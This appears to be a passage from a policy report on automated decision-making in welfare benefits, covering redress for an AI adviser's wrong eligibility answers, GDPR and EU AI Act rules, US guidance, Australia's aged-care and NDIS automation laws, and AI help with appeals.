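Suppose the search finds 600 answers based on the old limit. The result was the same under either limit for 520 of them. The other 80 answers went to people with incomes between the two limits, so the adviser wrongly told them they earned too much. If each person loses $150 a month, together they lose $12,000 a month until the error is corrected.

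Fifty of the 80 left contact details, so the owner can write to them. For the other 30, it can put a notice in the adviser, in benefits offices and on charities' websites. That will miss some people, and the agency can't find them through its records, because most of these people never applied. The records would be more useful if the adviser had wrongly told people not to report a pay rise, because the agency could review every debt caused by an unreported rise without looking at private conversations.

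The final payment depends on the law. SNAP agencies must restore up to 12 months of benefits that a household lost through the state's error, but it's unclear whether this rule covers a chatbot's wrong answer to someone who never applied. If no such rule applies, the agency might pay the woman only from 9 December.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and benefits agencies usually rely on such laws. The rule covers simple calculations as well as AI, so it could have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

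Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the rule harder to avoid. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman refused a cheap mobile phone contract, it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula alone isn't enough.

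By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, an AI adviser's opinion about a claimant could count as a decision under GDPR if agency staff routinely follow it. Advice given directly to a claimant probably wouldn't, because she decides what to do with it. But she can still ask for a copy of her personal data, including her conversation, as long as the adviser's owner can identify it as hers, which could help if she didn't save a transcript.

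The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the rule. Organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act gives people harmed by a decision based on such a system a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027, and the right to an explanation will probably be delayed too, because it depends on the same classification.

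The AI Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's "logic trees" might therefore fall outside it, although they harmed more people than many AI systems have. The Act does cover AI advisers, though they may not count as high-risk. An agency's adviser that explains rules in general doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility, but one that takes a claimant's facts and tells her she would probably qualify comes much closer to doing so. Any chatbot must at least make clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

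### US federal requirements

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* concern the government taking away a benefit that a person already receives. Someone whose benefit is about to stop can rely on them, but someone an adviser told not to apply has received no decision and lost no payment. SNAP's regulations are slightly broader, because they offer a hearing to any household aggrieved by a state action that affects its participation. A person whom a state chatbot told not to apply could argue that the advice was such an action, though the hearing officer would have no case file to review.

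No general federal law gives people a right to challenge an automated decision. The nearest equivalent is M-25-21, guidance the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It directs federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

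This guidance is an instruction to agencies, so a claimant can't easily enforce it in court. It also doesn't generally bind the states, which run SNAP. It might not cover America.gov's advice either, since the government could argue that the user, not the chatbot, decides whether to apply.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (recommendation 17.1). It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek a review. It also said that departments should explain in plain language how the automation works, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit the systems for technical faults, fairness and ease of use (recommendation 17.2).

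The government accepted both but has passed no such law. It held a consultation in late 2024, and in July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. That January, the country's information regulator checked 23 agencies with authority to use automated decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

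Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the private member's bill she introduced on 7 September. It would require openness about automation, human oversight with the power to override high-risk decisions, and fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says the bill would carry out both recommendations. Such bills seldom pass without government support, but there was already a strong argument for this one from aged care.

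#### An aged-care result that assessors can't change

Older Australians can get government-funded help at home through the Support at Home programme. An assessor visits, asks about the person's health and daily life, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, an algorithm has used those answers to set the level of funding. Some people whose health had declined asked for more help and received a lower classification than before. By March 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review.

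The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, defended the process in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), saying that qualified people collect the information, the software applies the rules objectively, and a second official signs off the result. But according to an internal note in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), that official must follow the method set by the rules. Their sign-off therefore adds little protection when the method gives the wrong result.

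According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He noted that assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

Politicians and officials have proposed several repairs:

- The department lets assessors reopen an assessment and amend it but not overrule the tool, as The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports. This helps if an answer is wrong. If every answer is true and the result is still wrong, an honest assessor has nothing to amend.
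- The government plans to allow human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect", according to the industry body Ageing Australia. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Someone placed one level too low may not meet that test.
- An opposition bill, which the Senate has passed, would make the tool support assessors' judgment instead of replacing it. Aged Care Guide reports that decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and that anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the result was wrong could ask for a reassessment.

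The opposition bill comes closest to repairing the harm for the whole group, but people would still have to suspect a mistake and ask for a reassessment. The department could instead search its records for everyone whose funding level fell even though their recorded needs had grown, and reassess them without waiting for a request.

The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July. In late November, a Senate committee was still calling for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

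#### A disability law that lets only one official replace a result

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Its agency handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many with the help of software. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill that authorises more automation, among many other changes, and it became law the next day (NDIS, 2026).

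The law allows software to make decisions that involve discretion or judgment, under conditions set out in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The agency's chief executive must first publish a procedure listing objective circumstances and the result that follows from each. For example, software might approve a cheap item of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A case that doesn't match the listed circumstances goes to a human. Existing notices must also disclose that a computer made the decision.

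If the software gets a case wrong, only the chief executive can use the new power to replace the result, and the power can't be delegated. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, objected that this would create a bottleneck. Staff who saw a mistake couldn't correct it, and the chief executive would have no duty to consider a request.

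The department answers that people keep the same rights of review as if an official had made the decision. Those rights are an important protection, but the person has to ask for a review, even if staff may already have noticed the mistake. The law also leaves a decision valid, though courts can still review it, if the agency fails to disclose the computer's role or to take reasonable steps to make sure the program works lawfully. The department argues that thousands of automated decisions a day would otherwise be open to doubt.

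Parliament added some safeguards that Robodebt lacked. The agency must explain a debt and give the participant 28 days to respond, then say whether it will recover the money and why. People without the required records can offer other evidence, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

Failing to respond to the agency also has less drastic consequences. The agency must try to reach someone at least five times over three to four months before it can suspend their plan for not responding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) adds that attempts don't count while the person is homeless or in hospital.

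A bigger dispute concerns the new way of setting support budgets, which starts on 1 April 2027. Assessors will interview people using a tool called I-CAN. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that staff won't be able to amend the generated plan, only request another assessment with different inputs. They also understood from consultation papers that the independent tribunal could no longer change a plan directly, only order a new assessment. The final rules may differ, and the August law doesn't itself authorise software to set these budgets alone.

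If the tribunal loses that power, the change could affect many people. In 2025–26, 64% of NDIS cases at the tribunal ended with a changed outcome, according to an ABC News report summarised by abilityNEWS (2026). Under the reported plan, someone who won could go back to the same tool and get the same result.

The disability law gives little protection against wrong advice. According to its memorandum, a program that only assists an official generally needs no special authority, so the new rules would usually not cover an AI adviser for caseworkers. They would not cover an adviser for the public either, because it makes no decisions.

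### AI help with appeals

Justice Brennan's point about letters is weaker now that anyone with a phone can ask an AI to write one. An AI adviser can also explain a notice, work out the deadline, put events in order and list missing evidence, in many languages and at any hour. Few people challenge decisions, but many who do win, so this could help a lot of people who are owed money.

It can also mislead them. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty of about £3,265 and cited nine earlier rulings in support. None of them existed. The tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had produced them and accepted that she hadn't known they were fake, but she lost the appeal. HMRC and the tribunal had spent time looking for the cases. Newer models that search legal databases should invent fewer rulings, but they can still misdescribe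 real ones.

Most benefits appeals depend on facts, such as how far someone can walk or when a job ended, so claimants seldom need to cite a case. An AI adviser should concentrate on the facts and evidence. If it cites a ruling, ordinary software should check that the ruling exists and link to the text.

It is harder to say whether an AI adviser should recommend an appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would leave that choice to people, but some claimants with good cases will give up if the adviser never mentions that similar appeals often succeed. However, a British tribunal hearing a disability benefit appeal can reduce the award as well as raise it. The adviser should explain both possibilities and help the claimant reach a human adviser before the deadline.

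More appeals also mean longer waits. Suppose a tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a month, and AI help raises the number of appeals from 1,000 to 1,300. After a year, 3,600 people are waiting, more than three months' work for the tribunal. If 60% of the extra appeals succeed, 180 people a month recover money they would otherwise have lost. Making appeals harder would shorten the queue at those people's expense. The agency would do better to correct clear mistakes before a hearing.

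British benefits tribunals can also put appeals that share a fault on hold while they decide one lead case. But when a higher tribunal or court finds that the benefits department misread the law, other claimants can generally use the ruling only for the period after it. People who had already appealed may do better, so the rule gives claimants a reason to appeal early, and AI makes that much easier.
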